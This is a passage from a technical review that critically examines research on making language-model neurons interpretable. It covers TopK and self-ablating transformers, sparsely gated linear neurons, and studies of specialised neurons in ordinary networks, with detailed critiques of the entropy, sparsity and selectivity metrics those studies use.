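The follow-up by Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2026), a short Japanese paper also titled *TopK Language Models*, reports better results. Its TopK model has lower perplexity than the dense baseline, and its average accuracy on the six benchmarks is 36.42%, compared with 37.69% for the baseline. The paper gives the perplexities as 2.246 and 2.465, but these must be natural logarithms, because the dense models' figures match the logarithms of the 2025 perplexities. The table above converts them back.

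However, the TopK model's stream is now three times as wide as the baseline's. Its perplexity of 9.45 is close to the 9.33 of the dense model with a width of 2,048, so it needs about 1.5 times the width to predict text equally well. Its accuracy on ARC-Easy is still ten points below the narrower baseline's. The accuracies also can't be compared across the two papers, because what appears to be the same dense model scores 32.11% on HellaSwag in the first and 37.39% in the second.

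Another difficulty is that the follow-up measures interpretability only on TopK models with widths of 1,024 and 2,048. It therefore doesn't show that the model with a width of 3,072, which comes close to the baseline in performance, is interpretable.

### Token entropy

Takahashi and colleagues' main evidence for interpretability consists of two entropy measures. Token entropy measures how widely an entry spreads its activity over the vocabulary. For each token t, one adds up the entry's activations wherever t occurs and divides by the length of the text, which gives m_t. Then

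p_t = m_t / Σ_s m_s

H = −Σ_t p_t ln p_t

where s and t run over the 32,000 tokens of the vocabulary. The entropy is zero if the entry is active on a single token. It reaches its maximum of ln 32,000, or 10.4, if every token accounts for the same share of the activity.

In the 24-layer dense models, token entropy averages 9.3 to 9.5 in the first layers, drops sharply between layers 5 and 7, and then climbs back to between 8 and 9 near the output. In the TopK models, it stays between 6 and 7 until the last two layers, where the competition ends and the entropy rises abruptly. Takahashi and colleagues infer that TopK makes individual entries more specialised.

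The measure falls whenever an entry is active on fewer tokens, whatever those tokens mean. An entry that divides its activity equally among n tokens has an entropy of ln n. With 64 winners among 2,048 entries, an average entry is active about 3.1% of the time. If an entry divided its activity equally among 3.1% of the vocabulary, or 1,000 tokens, chosen at random, its entropy would be 6.9, within the range reported for the TopK models. With a width of 1,024, the same procedure would select 2,000 tokens and give an entropy of 7.6. By the same arithmetic, the wider model should have the lower entropy, as Takahashi and colleagues found.

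The drop in entropy is informative, because an entry that was active at random moments, regardless of the token, would still spread its activity over the whole vocabulary. Low entropy shows that an entry's activity depends on which token is present, but the tokens it responds to may have nothing in common. For example, an entry active only on "Seoul" and "HTTP" would have an entropy of at most 0.69 despite having two unrelated meanings. Entropy can also be high for an entry with a single meaning, such as one that detects sarcasm, since sarcasm can involve almost any word.

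Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of those models with random weights. For each SAE feature, they measured the entropy over tokens in the examples that activated it most. Features from the randomised models tended to have lower entropy than those from the trained models. In many settings, automatic descriptions also predicted the two kinds of feature about equally well.

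A feature can therefore be specific to a few tokens and easy to describe even if the model has learned nothing. In the trained models, entropy rose with depth, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract properties that many different words can express. The TopK models have low entropy at every depth until the competition stops. This might mean their entries mostly track individual words, although the two studies measured different things, so their curves needn't match.

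The formula also works only if the shares p_t are not negative, since a negative number has no real logarithm. ReLU would guarantee this for the TopK entries, but entries of an ordinary residual stream are often negative. Takahashi and colleagues don't say how they handled negative values, and the choice could considerably affect the dense models' entropy.

### Semantic entropy

The second measure is meant to capture whether the tokens that activate an entry are related. Takahashi and colleagues compute it in four steps:

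1. Select the tokens on which the entry's average activation exceeds a high threshold, set at 70% of the 99.9th percentile of all such averages.
2. Calculate the cosine similarity between the embeddings of each pair of selected tokens. An embedding is the vector that represents a token, and related tokens tend to have similar embeddings.
3. Sort the pairs into 1,000 bins by similarity, giving more weight to pairs of common tokens.
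4. Calculate the entropy of the distribution over bins, using logarithms to base 2.

The dense models average 4.3 to 4.4 in all layers. The TopK models average between 3.0 and 3.7, except in the last two layers, where the average again rises sharply. The maximum possible value is log₂ 1,000, or about 10.

Semantic entropy measures how much the similarities vary, not how high they are. Suppose an entry responds to "snow", "invoice" and "trumpet", and every pair has a similarity of 0.02. All three pairs fall into the same bin, so the entropy is zero, the best possible score, even though the words are unrelated. An entry for animals might score worse because "dog" is closer to "wolf" than to "herring".

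The number of selected tokens also limits the score. Five tokens form ten pairs, which can occupy at most ten bins, so their entropy can't exceed log₂ 10, or about 3.3. An entry can therefore get a low score just because few tokens exceed the threshold. The paper doesn't report how many tokens exceed it in each model, so one can't tell how much of the drop reflects meaning. Comparing the average similarity of the selected tokens with that of a random set of the same size would be a more direct measure.

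The threshold keeps only the tokens with the highest average activation, so even a better measure of their similarity would show just that an entry is coherent at its highest activations.

### A comparison with arbitrary axes

TopK gives the residual stream a privileged basis. A dense residual stream has none in principle, so each of its entries could mix many clean features, and that mixing alone could give the entry a high token entropy.

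In practice, the dense stream's axes are somewhat special. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) provisionally attributes this to the Adam optimizer. But the model doesn't seem to need this alignment with the axes. According to *S2D* (2026), earlier work found that rotating the basis removes the unusually large entries that Adam produces, with no loss of performance.

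Comparing TopK entries with dense entries therefore mainly shows that a layer with a privileged basis has more token-specific axes than one without. It would be more relevant to test whether TopK entries are clearer than the best units one could find in a dense model, which would be its MLP neurons or the features of an SAE trained on its stream with 64 features active at a time. Takahashi and colleagues write that TopK provides interpretability comparable to that of SAEs, but they don't report an SAE's scores on either measure.

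A simpler control would be to keep only the 64 largest entries at each position in the dense model's stream and recalculate both entropies. This would apply the same sparsity to a model that had never trained with it. If the entropies fell almost as far as in the TopK model, the drop would be an artifact of the measurement. If they stayed high, training with competition must have changed what the entries represent.

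### Steering with one entry

Takahashi and colleagues also tested whether single entries affect what the model writes. They chose entries with low semantic entropy, labelled them by hand from the tokens that activated them most, and added a constant between 5 and 30 to one entry at every position. The model then continued the prompt "Once upon a time,".

Without intervention, the model began a story about two brothers. With the "history" entry raised, it wrote about people whom the Romans and Greeks called primitive. With "science" raised, it wrote a story in which a young man from Kiev visits some scientists. Raising "number" produced a string of number words such as "seventeen" and "fourteen", joined by colons. Raising "work" produced a repetitive passage about a power plant and an engine "being driven by a huge engine".

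These examples show that changing one coordinate can push the text towards a topic, which is stronger evidence than a correlation with tokens. But the published passage for "work" never uses the word and is mostly about machinery, so "engines" or "power" might describe the entry's effect just as well. The paper gives four selected examples, with no success rate across entries and no comparison with a dense model. Steering also tests only the effect of raising an entry. An entry that promotes scientific text could still be active on several unrelated kinds of input.

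Regardless of these examples, the design has the advantage that a researcher can follow coordinate 894 directly, because it is the same coordinate in every layer and at every stage of training. Takahashi and colleagues tracked its response to the token "work". During the first 1,000 or so training steps, it responded selectively to that token only in the lower layers, but later it did so in nearly all layers. With SAEs trained separately on each layer and checkpoint, a researcher would first have to match up their different features. However, the example concerns a single word, which the stream could simply carry upward from the input.

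### Gates that exist only during training

Takahashi and colleagues' competition remains after training, and so does its drawback. Ferrao and colleagues tried to make neurons easier to interpret without restricting the finished model. They trained small language models on TinyStories with a k-winner-take-all constraint on both the neurons and the units of the attention layers, and removed the constraint after training.

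The model learns a gate for each unit along with its other weights. Each gate gets a score that depends on the text. The k gates with the highest scores stay open, and the rest turn their units off. The "local" variant sets the gates separately for each layer, while the "global" variant sets them for all layers together. As in stochastic LWTA, a hard choice of winners has no useful gradient, so training needs a smooth substitute.

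The loss has two parts:

total loss = loss without gates + loss with gates

The part without gates trains the model to predict text with all its units available, as they will be when it runs later. The part with gates trains it to predict the same text with only a few units. Like other forms of competition, this should favour features that a few neurons can represent. Both parts use the same weights, so this organisation will ideally remain after the gates are removed.

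An advantage of self-ablation is that any improvement has to come from the weights, because the model has no gates when it runs normally. In the Sparse Transformer, by contrast, some of the gain could come from TopK deleting weak activations that descriptions would fail to predict.

Ferrao and colleagues tested interpretability in four ways. They searched for circuits and found more localised ones than in the baseline. They trained SAEs on the models and found more concentrated representations. They scored automatically written descriptions of neurons, which averaged 0.46, compared with 0.41 for the baseline. They also built graphs of the token sequences that activate each neuron, following *Neuron to Graph*, and took the result as further evidence of specialisation.

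The two tests of individual neurons are narrower than the others. The description scores come only from the global model with k = 2, and the graphs come from one self-ablating model that the paper doesn't identify. They can't show whether local gates or other values of k have the same effect. The increase of 0.05 is also modest. Korznikov and colleagues' scores are on a different scale, so the gains aren't directly comparable, but the gap of 0.20 between their sparse model and the dense model of equal width is much less likely to be due to chance.

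The graphs have the same weakness as token entropy, because a neuron that responds to fewer token sequences needs a smaller graph even if those sequences are unrelated. The circuit and SAE results concern how the model distributes its computation, but the neurons in a small circuit could still have several other functions.

The constraint also worsens the model's predictions, even though the gates are absent at the end. In the worst variant, perplexity rose from 5.73 to 6.97, an increase of about 22%. This is slightly more than the paper's stated upper limit of 20% and close to the 25% for Takahashi and colleagues' largest model. The finished model can use all its units, but its weights are a compromise between the two losses.

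### More specialised and less sparse

*Self-Ablating Transformers: More Interpretability, Less Sparsity* reports that neurons became more specialised while the model as a whole became less sparse. Ferrao and colleagues infer that greater specialisation doesn't require most of the network to be inactive.

This is possible in principle, because nothing keeps a self-ablating model sparse once the gates are removed. A neuron could detect one common feature better than before and also be active more often.

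However, the measurement doesn't establish that this happened. Ferrao and colleagues measured sparsity with the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values in a list of numbers, and took a larger norm to mean less sparsity. The paper describes these numbers as activations in the introduction but as weights in the results section, and sparsity in weights is different from sparsity in activations.

The L1 norm also depends on the size of the numbers. The list (2, 0, 0, 0) has a norm of 2, while (0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4) has a norm of 1.6, so by this measure the list with a single active neuron is less sparse. Training with gates could easily increase the norm, because a few open units have to carry a signal that many units would otherwise share. The apparent paradox may therefore only reflect larger activations. The share of activations close to zero, or the L1 norm divided by the vector's Euclidean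 length, would show whether the models were really less sparse.

### Choosing neurons with a separate gate

In both previous designs, competition makes predictions worse than those of a dense baseline of the same size. Schug instead looked for the kind of layer that gives the best predictions for a fixed amount of computation. He settled on a layer of sparsely gated linear neurons, which he calls sgatlin, to replace the MLP layer of a transformer.

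The layer has 16 parallel channels, each with its own pool of neurons. A gate gives every neuron in a channel a score and selects the eight with the highest scores. The channel's output is

Σ_i g_i w_i^out (w_i^in · z)

where z is the layer's input, the sum runs over the eight selected neurons, and g_i is the gate's score for neuron i. The weights w_i^in determine the neuron's response, and w_i^out determines what it adds to the residual stream. The layer adds up the outputs of all 16 channels, so 128 neurons are active on each token.

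Scoring thousands of neurons individually would take a lot of computation, so Schug's gate treats each channel as a square grid and calculates one score per row and one per column. A neuron's score combines its row and column scores. For 10,000 neurons, the gate calculates 200 scores and then finds the eight best combinations. With pools of this size, the layer would have 160,000 neurons and use 0.08% of them for each token.

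A side effect is that neurons in the same row or column share part of their score. Schug found that such neurons tend to be active together. Two neurons may therefore be active on the same text partly because of their positions in the grid.

### Linear neurons in LWTA and in sgatlin

Like LWTA units, Schug's neurons have no activation function such as ReLU. But in LWTA the response both decides the winner and provides the output, while Schug separates these roles.

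In the earlier example, the neurons in block A have responses (2.0, −1.0, 0.5, 0.1), and LWTA passes on 2.0. Suppose a separate gate instead gives these neurons scores of (0.2, 0.9, 0.1, 0.4) and selects the one with the highest score. The second neuron then wins, even though its response is the lowest of the four, and its output is 0.9 × (−1.0) = −0.9.

Schug's neurons are harder to label because they have a gate side as well as an input side and an output side. The gate might select a neuron whenever a character's name appears, while the neuron's response depends on something else, such as whether the character is an animal. A label based only on when the neuron is active would miss this. A neuron's output can also be positive on some inputs and negative on others, so it could have a separate meaning for each sign, as in the weight-sparse transformers that use AbsTopK.

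With fixed winners, an LWTA block is a linear function of its input. A sgatlin layer is linear only if one also holds the gate's scores fixed, as Schug does when he describes the resulting circuits. Otherwise, the layer multiplies two linear functions of the input, the score and the response, and their product isn't linear.

This multiplication may help explain why the layer works without an activation function. Schug attributes the layer's nonlinear processing to selecting the top neurons, but multiplying score by response would provide some nonlinearity even if the same neurons won on every input.

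### Results at equal compute

Schug trained language models on SlimPajama, a large and varied collection of text, with four compute budgets from 10¹⁷ to 6 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations. He compared sgatlin with two dense layers (an ordinary GELU MLP and a gated version called SwiGLU) and two mixture-of-experts layers. One of these had 16 large experts and used two at a time. The other, PEER, already had single-neuron experts but kept their activation function.

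For each combination of layer and compute budget, he trained models of several sizes, each on as much text as the budget allowed. The largest had about 4 billion parameters. He reports that sgatlin improved perplexity across the budgets. The mixture-of-experts layers also did better than the dense ones, so much of the advantage probably comes from having many parameters and using few of them at a time.

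The clearest numbers come from variations on a model with 1.2 billion parameters at the largest budget:

| Version | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| sgatlin | 18.19 |
| with PEER's method of choosing neurons | 18.30 |
| with Swish added to the neurons | 20.64 |
| with GELU added | 20.84 |
| with ReLU added | 21.09 |

Adding any of the three activation functions makes predictions clearly worse. An extra function limits what a selected neuron can pass on. In the example above, the gate selects a neuron whose response is −1.0, and ReLU would then set that response to zero.

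Comparing models at equal compute favours sparse models, because it ignores the memory that inactive neurons need. Schug also acknowledges that equal numbers of operations don't mean equal training time, since current chips are built for dense calculations. However, he chose the training settings by testing a dense SwiGLU model, which should, if anything, favour the dense baselines.

These results are compatible with the losses in the other models. Takahashi and colleagues compared models of equal width, where sparsity only removes activity. In Schug's comparison, the computation saved by sparsity could be used for more neurons or more text. His results suggest that competition among single neurons need not make a language model worse for a given amount of training computation, at least at the small amounts he tested.

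### A case study of neuron sets

To study interpretability, Schug trained a four-layer sgatlin model on TinyStories. He examined circuits, which he defined as sets of active neurons together with their gate scores. Two circuits are similar if the gate gives similar scores to the same neurons.

He first mapped the circuits for the 100 most common tokens in 128 unseen stories, placing similar circuits close together. Punctuation marks formed clusters, as did forms of "to be", and characters' names lay near the pronouns. Between 97% and 99% of the neurons in each layer were active at least once, so the model used nearly all of its pool.

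He then took a sentence about a big dog named Max and searched for the most similar circuits in other stories. For "dog", he found circuits from the words "bunny", "kitten", "cat" and "mouse", as well as one from "robot". For "Max", he found other names. For "wore", the closest circuits were quite distant and had no apparent connection with clothing.

Some of the closest matches are uninformative because a language model that has read the same words will perform the same calculation, whether or not its neurons are interpretable. For the word "big", four circuits from other stories were almost identical to the original, but all four came after the words "time, there was a", apparently from the standard opening of a fairy tale.

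In a final experiment, Schug tested whether circuits carry simple facts, such as that the turtle in a story was slow. He gave the model a prompt like "The turtle was" and replaced its gate scores with those from a prompt about a different noun. This moved the prediction part of the way towards the other noun's adjective. Replacing the scores at the noun had more effect than at "was", and replacing them in all layers had much more effect than in any single layer. Schug describes the effects as moderate and suggests that other parts of the model also store these facts.

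The case study does not include an ordinary dense model trained on the same stories as a control. Such a model's activations might also group names with names and animals with animals. Srivastava and colleagues' digit experiments give a reason to expect this, since the pattern of active ReLU neurons identified a digit almost as well as the pattern of LWTA winners.

A larger problem is that the analysis covers sets of neurons rather than single neurons. A set of 128 neurons can identify "an animal in the subject position" even if every neuron in it also belongs to many unrelated sets. Schug doesn't label individual neurons or claim that they are monosemantic. An AutoInterp test on single neurons from this model and from a dense model trained on the same stories would address whether they are, and it should take little compute for models of this size.

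Mixture-of-experts models provide some indirect evidence. Herbst, Lee and Wermter (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, found that neurons inside experts are significantly less polysemantic than those in dense models. They suggest that the router sends each expert only a restricted range of inputs, so its neurons have fewer unrelated things to represent. Schug's gate is the extreme case, in which each neuron is its own expert. But Korznikov and colleagues cite other work from 2026 for the view that the active units in mixture-of-experts models are still polysemantic.

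## Ordinary networks whose neurons specialise without built-in competition

Built-in competition helps only if it makes neurons clearer than they would be without it. Several studies from 2026 suggest that neurons in ordinary networks can already be fairly clear. Small sets of neurons can account for some of what an ordinary language model does, and neurons in simple networks can specialise without a rule that makes them compete.

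### Small circuits in an ordinary language model

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for circuits in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with about 459,000 MLP neurons. Their main task was subject-verb agreement. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has". For each of four sentence types, they used 300 pairs of sentences to find a circuit and 40 other pairs to test it. The sentences in a pair differ in whether the subject is singular or plural.

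They ranked neurons by their estimated effect on the model's preference for the correct verb:

(activation on the original sentence − activation on the altered sentence) × gradient

The gradient is the rate at which the preference changes with the neuron's activation. If a neuron has an activation of 3 for "The parents" and 1 for "The parent", and the gradient is 0.2, its score is 0.4. The gradient can change between those two activations, so the usual method, integrated gradients, averages it over several intermediate values. Arora and colleagues got better results with RelP, which treats the nonlinear parts of the model as fixed multipliers and calculates the gradient only once.

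To test a circuit, they kept its neurons and set all the others to their average activations. Faithfulness is the share of the neurons' effect that survives:

(preference with the circuit − preference with all neurons at their averages) / (normal preference − preference with all neurons at their averages)

If the normal preference is 5, the preference with all neurons at their averages is 1 and the circuit gives 4.6, faithfulness is 3.6/4, or 0.9. About 100 neurons were enough to control the model's choice of verb, and about 200 gave nearly perfect faithfulness. Setting only those 200 to their averages removed almost all of the effect. (A neuron counts again at each position in the sentence where it matters.)

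Circuits built from SAE features were about as large as those built from neurons' activations. Earlier comparisons had favoured SAEs, partly because they used the entries of an MLP layer's output as its neurons. That output has no privileged basis, and circuits built from its entries were about 100 times larger than those built from the neurons' activations. Arora and colleagues found much the same in two of Google's Gemma 2 models.

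### From Dallas to Austin

A second experiment used 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" To answer this one, the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. For the Dallas question, 257 neurons passed a threshold for their effect on the answer. Arora and colleagues picked 23 that had meaningful descriptions, which a language model had written in earlier work, and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

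Multiplying a group's activations by a constant changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". Suppressing the "Texas" neurons, for example, made the model name the capital of a different state. One neuron in the "say a capital" group had a similar role across the whole dataset, and scaling its activation changed the top answer from the capital to the state for most questions.

This is good evidence that a single ordinary neuron can have an identifiable role in a computation. It is weaker evidence about the typical neuron, because the 23 neurons are only 9% of the circuit and were selected for their descriptions. The researchers also chose a separate multiplier for each group and excluded 12 neurons that were active at many positions in every dataset. Some of the selected neurons fit their labels only loosely. One "Dallas" neuron responds mainly to Houston, and the description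 of one "say Austin" neuron is "words ending in 'un'".

### Why a small circuit can contain polysemantic neurons

As with the weight-sparse models, neurons in a small circuit can have other meanings outside the task. A neuron that responded to Korean text and HTTP requests could still belong to the circuit, because the sentences about secretaries and cars contain neither.

Superposition is also compatible with small circuits. In the earlier example, two blocks of four units represented 16 features, each with its own pair of units. Feature 1 used A1 and B1, and feature 6 used A2 and B2. A task that only required telling these two features apart would have a circuit of four units, although each unit also represents three other features. Similarly, if every feature uses ten neurons, a task that contrasts two features needs at most 20 neurons, however many other meanings those neurons have. Small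 circuits are therefore evidence against features spread over thousands of neurons, but not against neurons with several meanings.

The agreement circuits seem to contain some mixed neurons. Llama's neurons can have positive or negative activations, and each sign has its own automatic description. One of the neurons with the largest effects activates negatively on plural subjects in English, which suits the task, but seems to activate positively on plural forms of the verb "to be able to" in Spanish and Portuguese. Another neuron's descriptions mention chemical production for one sign and French verb forms such as "pourrait" for the other. These descriptions can be wrong, but they don't suggest that a neuron's role in the circuit is its only one.

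### Specialised neurons in plain MLPs

Artificial data let researchers check a neuron against every kind of input. In *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026) did this with networks that had a single layer of 4,096 neurons and no built-in competition.

In the first experiment, the data formed 25 equally common clusters. Each input was a list of 60 numbers. The first 25 showed which cluster the input belonged to, the next 25 each determined the correct output for one cluster, and the last ten were irrelevant. For an input from cluster 3, for example, the third number was close to 1, and the correct output was a function of the 28th number. The network had to learn this from inputs and correct outputs, without being told the clusters.

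The specialisation score measures whether a neuron's weights point towards the two directions that matter for one cluster:

S = max over clusters c of √((w·μ_c)² + (w·v_c)²) / |w|

Here w is the neuron's list of weights, μ_c is the direction that identifies cluster c, and v_c is the direction that predicts its output. A neuron counts as specialised if S is at least 0.9. For gated neurons, which multiply two weighted sums, both sets of weights must reach this threshold for the same cluster.

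The monosemanticity score is calculated from activations instead of weights. It is the neuron's average squared activation on its own cluster, divided by the sum of its average squared activations on all clusters. Abedsoltan and colleagues report the percentage of specialised neurons that score above one half. The last column below is the product of their two percentages, which gives the share of active neurons that pass both tests. A neuron counts as active if it belongs to the smallest set with 99.9% of the layer's total importance, which they calculate from the sizes of the weights.

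| Activation function | Active neurons | Specialised | Specialised neurons that are monosemantic | Active neurons that pass both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3,879 | 15.7% | 65.7% | 10% |
| GELU | 431 | 77.7% | 45.7% | 36% |
| ReGLU (gated) | 406 | 44.3% | 95.6% | 42% |
| SwiGLU (gated) | 249 | 57.7% | 71.8% | 41% |

When the researchers pointed the weights in random directions, almost no neurons counted as specialised, so training must have produced the alignment. The result also held for 50 clusters whose directions were not perpendicular, where 22% of active neurons passed both tests with ReLU and 75% with ReGLU. When three directions mattered in each cluster, the figures were 24% and 95%.

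The monosemanticity score covers all inputs, but its threshold is lenient. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 1 on its own cluster and 0.2 on each of the other 24. Squaring turns 0.2 into 0.04, so the other clusters contribute 0.96 in total. The neuron scores 1/1.96, or 0.51, and passes even though it is active on every cluster.

The data also make specialisation unusually advantageous. Each input belongs to exactly one cluster, the clusters are well separated, and the number that predicts the output in one cluster is noise in the others. With at most 50 clusters and 4,096 neurons, there are more than 80 neurons per cluster. Training minimises squared error, which also avoids the conditions under which cross-entropy favours mixed neurons. A more demanding experiment would have more clusters than neurons, or inputs that belong to several clusters.

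Abedsoltan and colleagues also prove that specialisation occurs early in training in a simplified ReLU network that starts with very small weights. The proof doesn't require well-separated clusters, but it concerns the direction of the weights and doesn't establish monosemanticity. Each neuron settles on a cluster independently and at random, so some clusters may attract many neurons and others none. With 25 clusters and a layer of 196 neurons, the theorem guarantees a 99% chance that every cluster gets at least one neuron.

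### Winner-take-most learning

In *Towards Understanding The Winner-Take-Most Behavior Of Neural Network Representations*, presented at the ESANN conference in April 2026, Peiffer, Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer describe how such preferences can grow during training. They trained networks with 1,000 ReLU neurons to sort noisy inputs into two classes. Each input was a list of 500 numbers containing one of 30 hidden patterns, and each class combined several patterns. The networks learned only the classes.

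Each neuron that Peiffer and colleagues examined came to respond very differently to different patterns within one of the two classes. Training raised a neuron's average response to a pattern if it was already relatively high and lowered it if it was low. Sometimes a neuron's responses differed more between patterns in the same class than between the two classes. The researchers call this "winner-take-most".

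Their explanation begins with the fact that a ReLU neuron learns only from inputs that activate it, so the patterns that activate it most often have the most influence on its weights. After about six passes through the data, the network classifies most inputs correctly, and the remaining error comes mainly from inputs whose noise makes them resemble the other class. Correcting these errors reduces the neuron's response to its weaker patterns but has less effect on its response to the stronger ones. Other neurons, which started with different random weights, can take over the patterns that this one loses.

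Peiffer and colleagues found three necessary conditions by removing them one at a time:

- With only one hidden neuron, no other neuron could handle the losing patterns.
- With too little noise, there were too few difficult inputs to drive the losing patterns down.
- Without a nonlinear activation function, every input influenced every neuron, whether or not it matched the neuron's weights.

In each case, the neurons separated the two classes without distinguishing the patterns within each class, and accuracy was only about 80%. The conditions were necessary in this experiment, which used simple data and one hidden layer. The paper also focuses on the neurons that most influence the output and doesn't count how many patterns each one favours, so "winner-take-most" neurons needn't be monosemantic.

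### Competition during learning and on each input

In winner-take-most learning, patterns compete for a neuron, whereas in an LWTA or TopK layer, neurons compete to respond to an input. Competition between patterns shapes the weights but does not limit how many neurons can be active afterwards. For example, a neuron that has specialised in snow can be inactive on every photograph without snow, and ten such neurons can all be active on the same photograph of snow.

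Competition on each input limits how many neurons are active by changing their activations. It can also silence a neuron that has correctly detected something, because other neurons responded more strongly.

Built-in competition normally affects learning too, because losing units learn little or nothing from an input. A similar rule already applies to ReLU neurons, as in winner-take-most learning. Competition is stricter because it also excludes inputs that activate a neuron too weakly for it to win. It therefore adds only the specialisation caused by this extra exclusion, which may be much less than the total specialisation in a competitive network.

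### Whether selective neurons matter

An older objection is that a neuron can be selective without being useful to the network. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, tested this in image classifiers. They measured class selectivity as

(m − r) / (m + r)

where m is a unit's average activation on the class that activates it most, and r is its average on all other classes. The index is 0 if all classes activate the unit equally and 1 if only one class activates it.

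Many earlier studies removed single units from trained networks. This can mislead, because if several units do the same job, removing one has little effect even if the job is essential. Removing units also can't show whether the network needed to learn selective ones. Leavitt and Morcos instead added the average index to the training objective, so they could reward or penalise selectivity throughout training.

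In a ResNet-18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, lowering the average selectivity index from 0.35 to 0.22 raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. At an index of 0.12, accuracy was about the same as at 0.35. A smaller network trained on CIFAR-10 lost only about two percentage points when its selectivity fell by a factor of 20. Rewarding selectivity reduced accuracy on Tiny ImageNet at every strength tested, to about 25% at the strongest. In the networks penalised for selectivity, the most selective combinations of units also became less selective, so the selectivity hadn't simply moved to other directions.

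These experiments show that the networks didn't need units devoted to single classes, but class selectivity is a poor measure of monosemanticity. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, a unit that responded equally to two unrelated classes and to nothing else would score 0.99 on the selectivity index, while a perfect detector of a property shared by half of the classes would score only 0.34. The index also can't detect a preference for particular patterns within a class, such as the preferences of Peiffer and colleagues' neurons.

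Rewarding selectivity also differs from making units compete. Most units in the networks with increased selectivity remained active on at least 80% of inputs, even after accuracy had fallen noticeably. The loss of accuracy therefore doesn't predict how much sparse activations would reduce accuracy.

Later work found that the importance of selective units depends on the layer and the stage of training. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues, 2023) followed ResNet-50 networks as they learned ImageNet. Class selectivity rose sharply in the first few epochs (passes through the training data), then fell in the early and middle layers. Penalising it from the start made the final network significantly worse, but penalising it from the fifth epoch onwards made little difference. In the last group of layers, selectivity stayed high,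 and at every stage of training, removing selective units did more damage than removing random ones. In the earlier layers, removing random units always did more damage. Ranadive and colleagues conclude that many of the selective units in those layers are left over from early training.

Language models provide stronger evidence that some interpretable neurons matter. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) studied "Rosetta neurons". Each has a counterpart in a separately trained model, and the two are each other's closest match in activation. They found 2,672 Rosetta neurons among the 36,864 MLP neurons of Pythia-160M, a small language model. Setting these to zero made the model's predictions far worse than zeroing the same number of other neurons from the same layers. The comparison neurons weren't chosen to have similar activation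 sizes, so part of the difference may be due to Rosetta neurons having larger activations, not to the importance of what they represent.

Another of their tests used one Rosetta neuron from Pythia-6.9B that seemed to detect JavaScript. They ranked functions in six programming languages by the neuron's average activation and selected about the top 6% of the text, which was JavaScript's share of the collection. The selection matched the true JavaScript functions almost perfectly, with an F1 score (which combines missed and wrongly selected items) of 0.98. A non-Rosetta neuron from the same layer, whose strongest examples had also looked like JavaScript, scored 0.09, and random selection scored 0.06.

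The second neuron again shows how little a neuron's strongest examples may reveal. The first neuron is impressively specific to JavaScript among programming languages, but the test contained only code, so it couldn't detect whether the neuron also responds to unrelated things in other text. Its high score shows that its activations carry information about JavaScript, but not that Pythia uses them.

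### How much room is left for built-in competition

Some neurons in a network without competition are already clear, so competition can only improve the rest. In the human test of SoLU, evaluators could interpret about 35% of neurons in most of the dense models. Dense neurons also scored above chance in the Sparse Transformer's AutoInterp test, at 0.667 for the model of equal width. In Abedsoltan and colleagues' most favourable experiment, 95% of active neurons passed both tests.

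Large models may have more room for improvement. Dravid and colleagues compared language models with about 100 million to 30 billion parameters and found that the number of Rosetta neurons grew roughly as the total number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. With a power of 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many Rosetta neurons, so their share falls by about 60%. Selectivity, measured indirectly by how strongly a neuron's output weights favour a few tokens, increased with model size in Rosetta neurons, while the average for other neurons stayed close to zero.

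Dravid and colleagues explain this pattern with a model in which features always outnumber neurons. The most important features get their own neurons, and a growing number of others share the rest. If that is right, most neurons in a large network could in principle become clearer, but making them compete wouldn't add the neurons needed to give every feature its own. The benefit of competition would then depend on also widening the network, as the Sparse Transformer did.

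The apparent benefit of competition can also depend on the dense baseline's activation function and on whether a study compares numbers or percentages of neurons. In the experiment with 25 clusters, replacing ReLU with ReGLU raised the share of active neurons that passed both tests from 10% to 42%, without any built-in competition. But the number that passed fell from about 400 to 170, because far fewer neurons were active.

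The circuits in Llama suggest that a short enough list of ordinary neurons may already explain a particular behaviour. Competition would then help only if it made the neurons on that list easier to describe. Researchers could test this directly with the released Sparse Transformer models. They could use RelP to find circuits for the same prompts in the sparse model and in the dense models of equal width and equal loss, then score descriptions of the circuits' neurons on text unrelated to those prompts.
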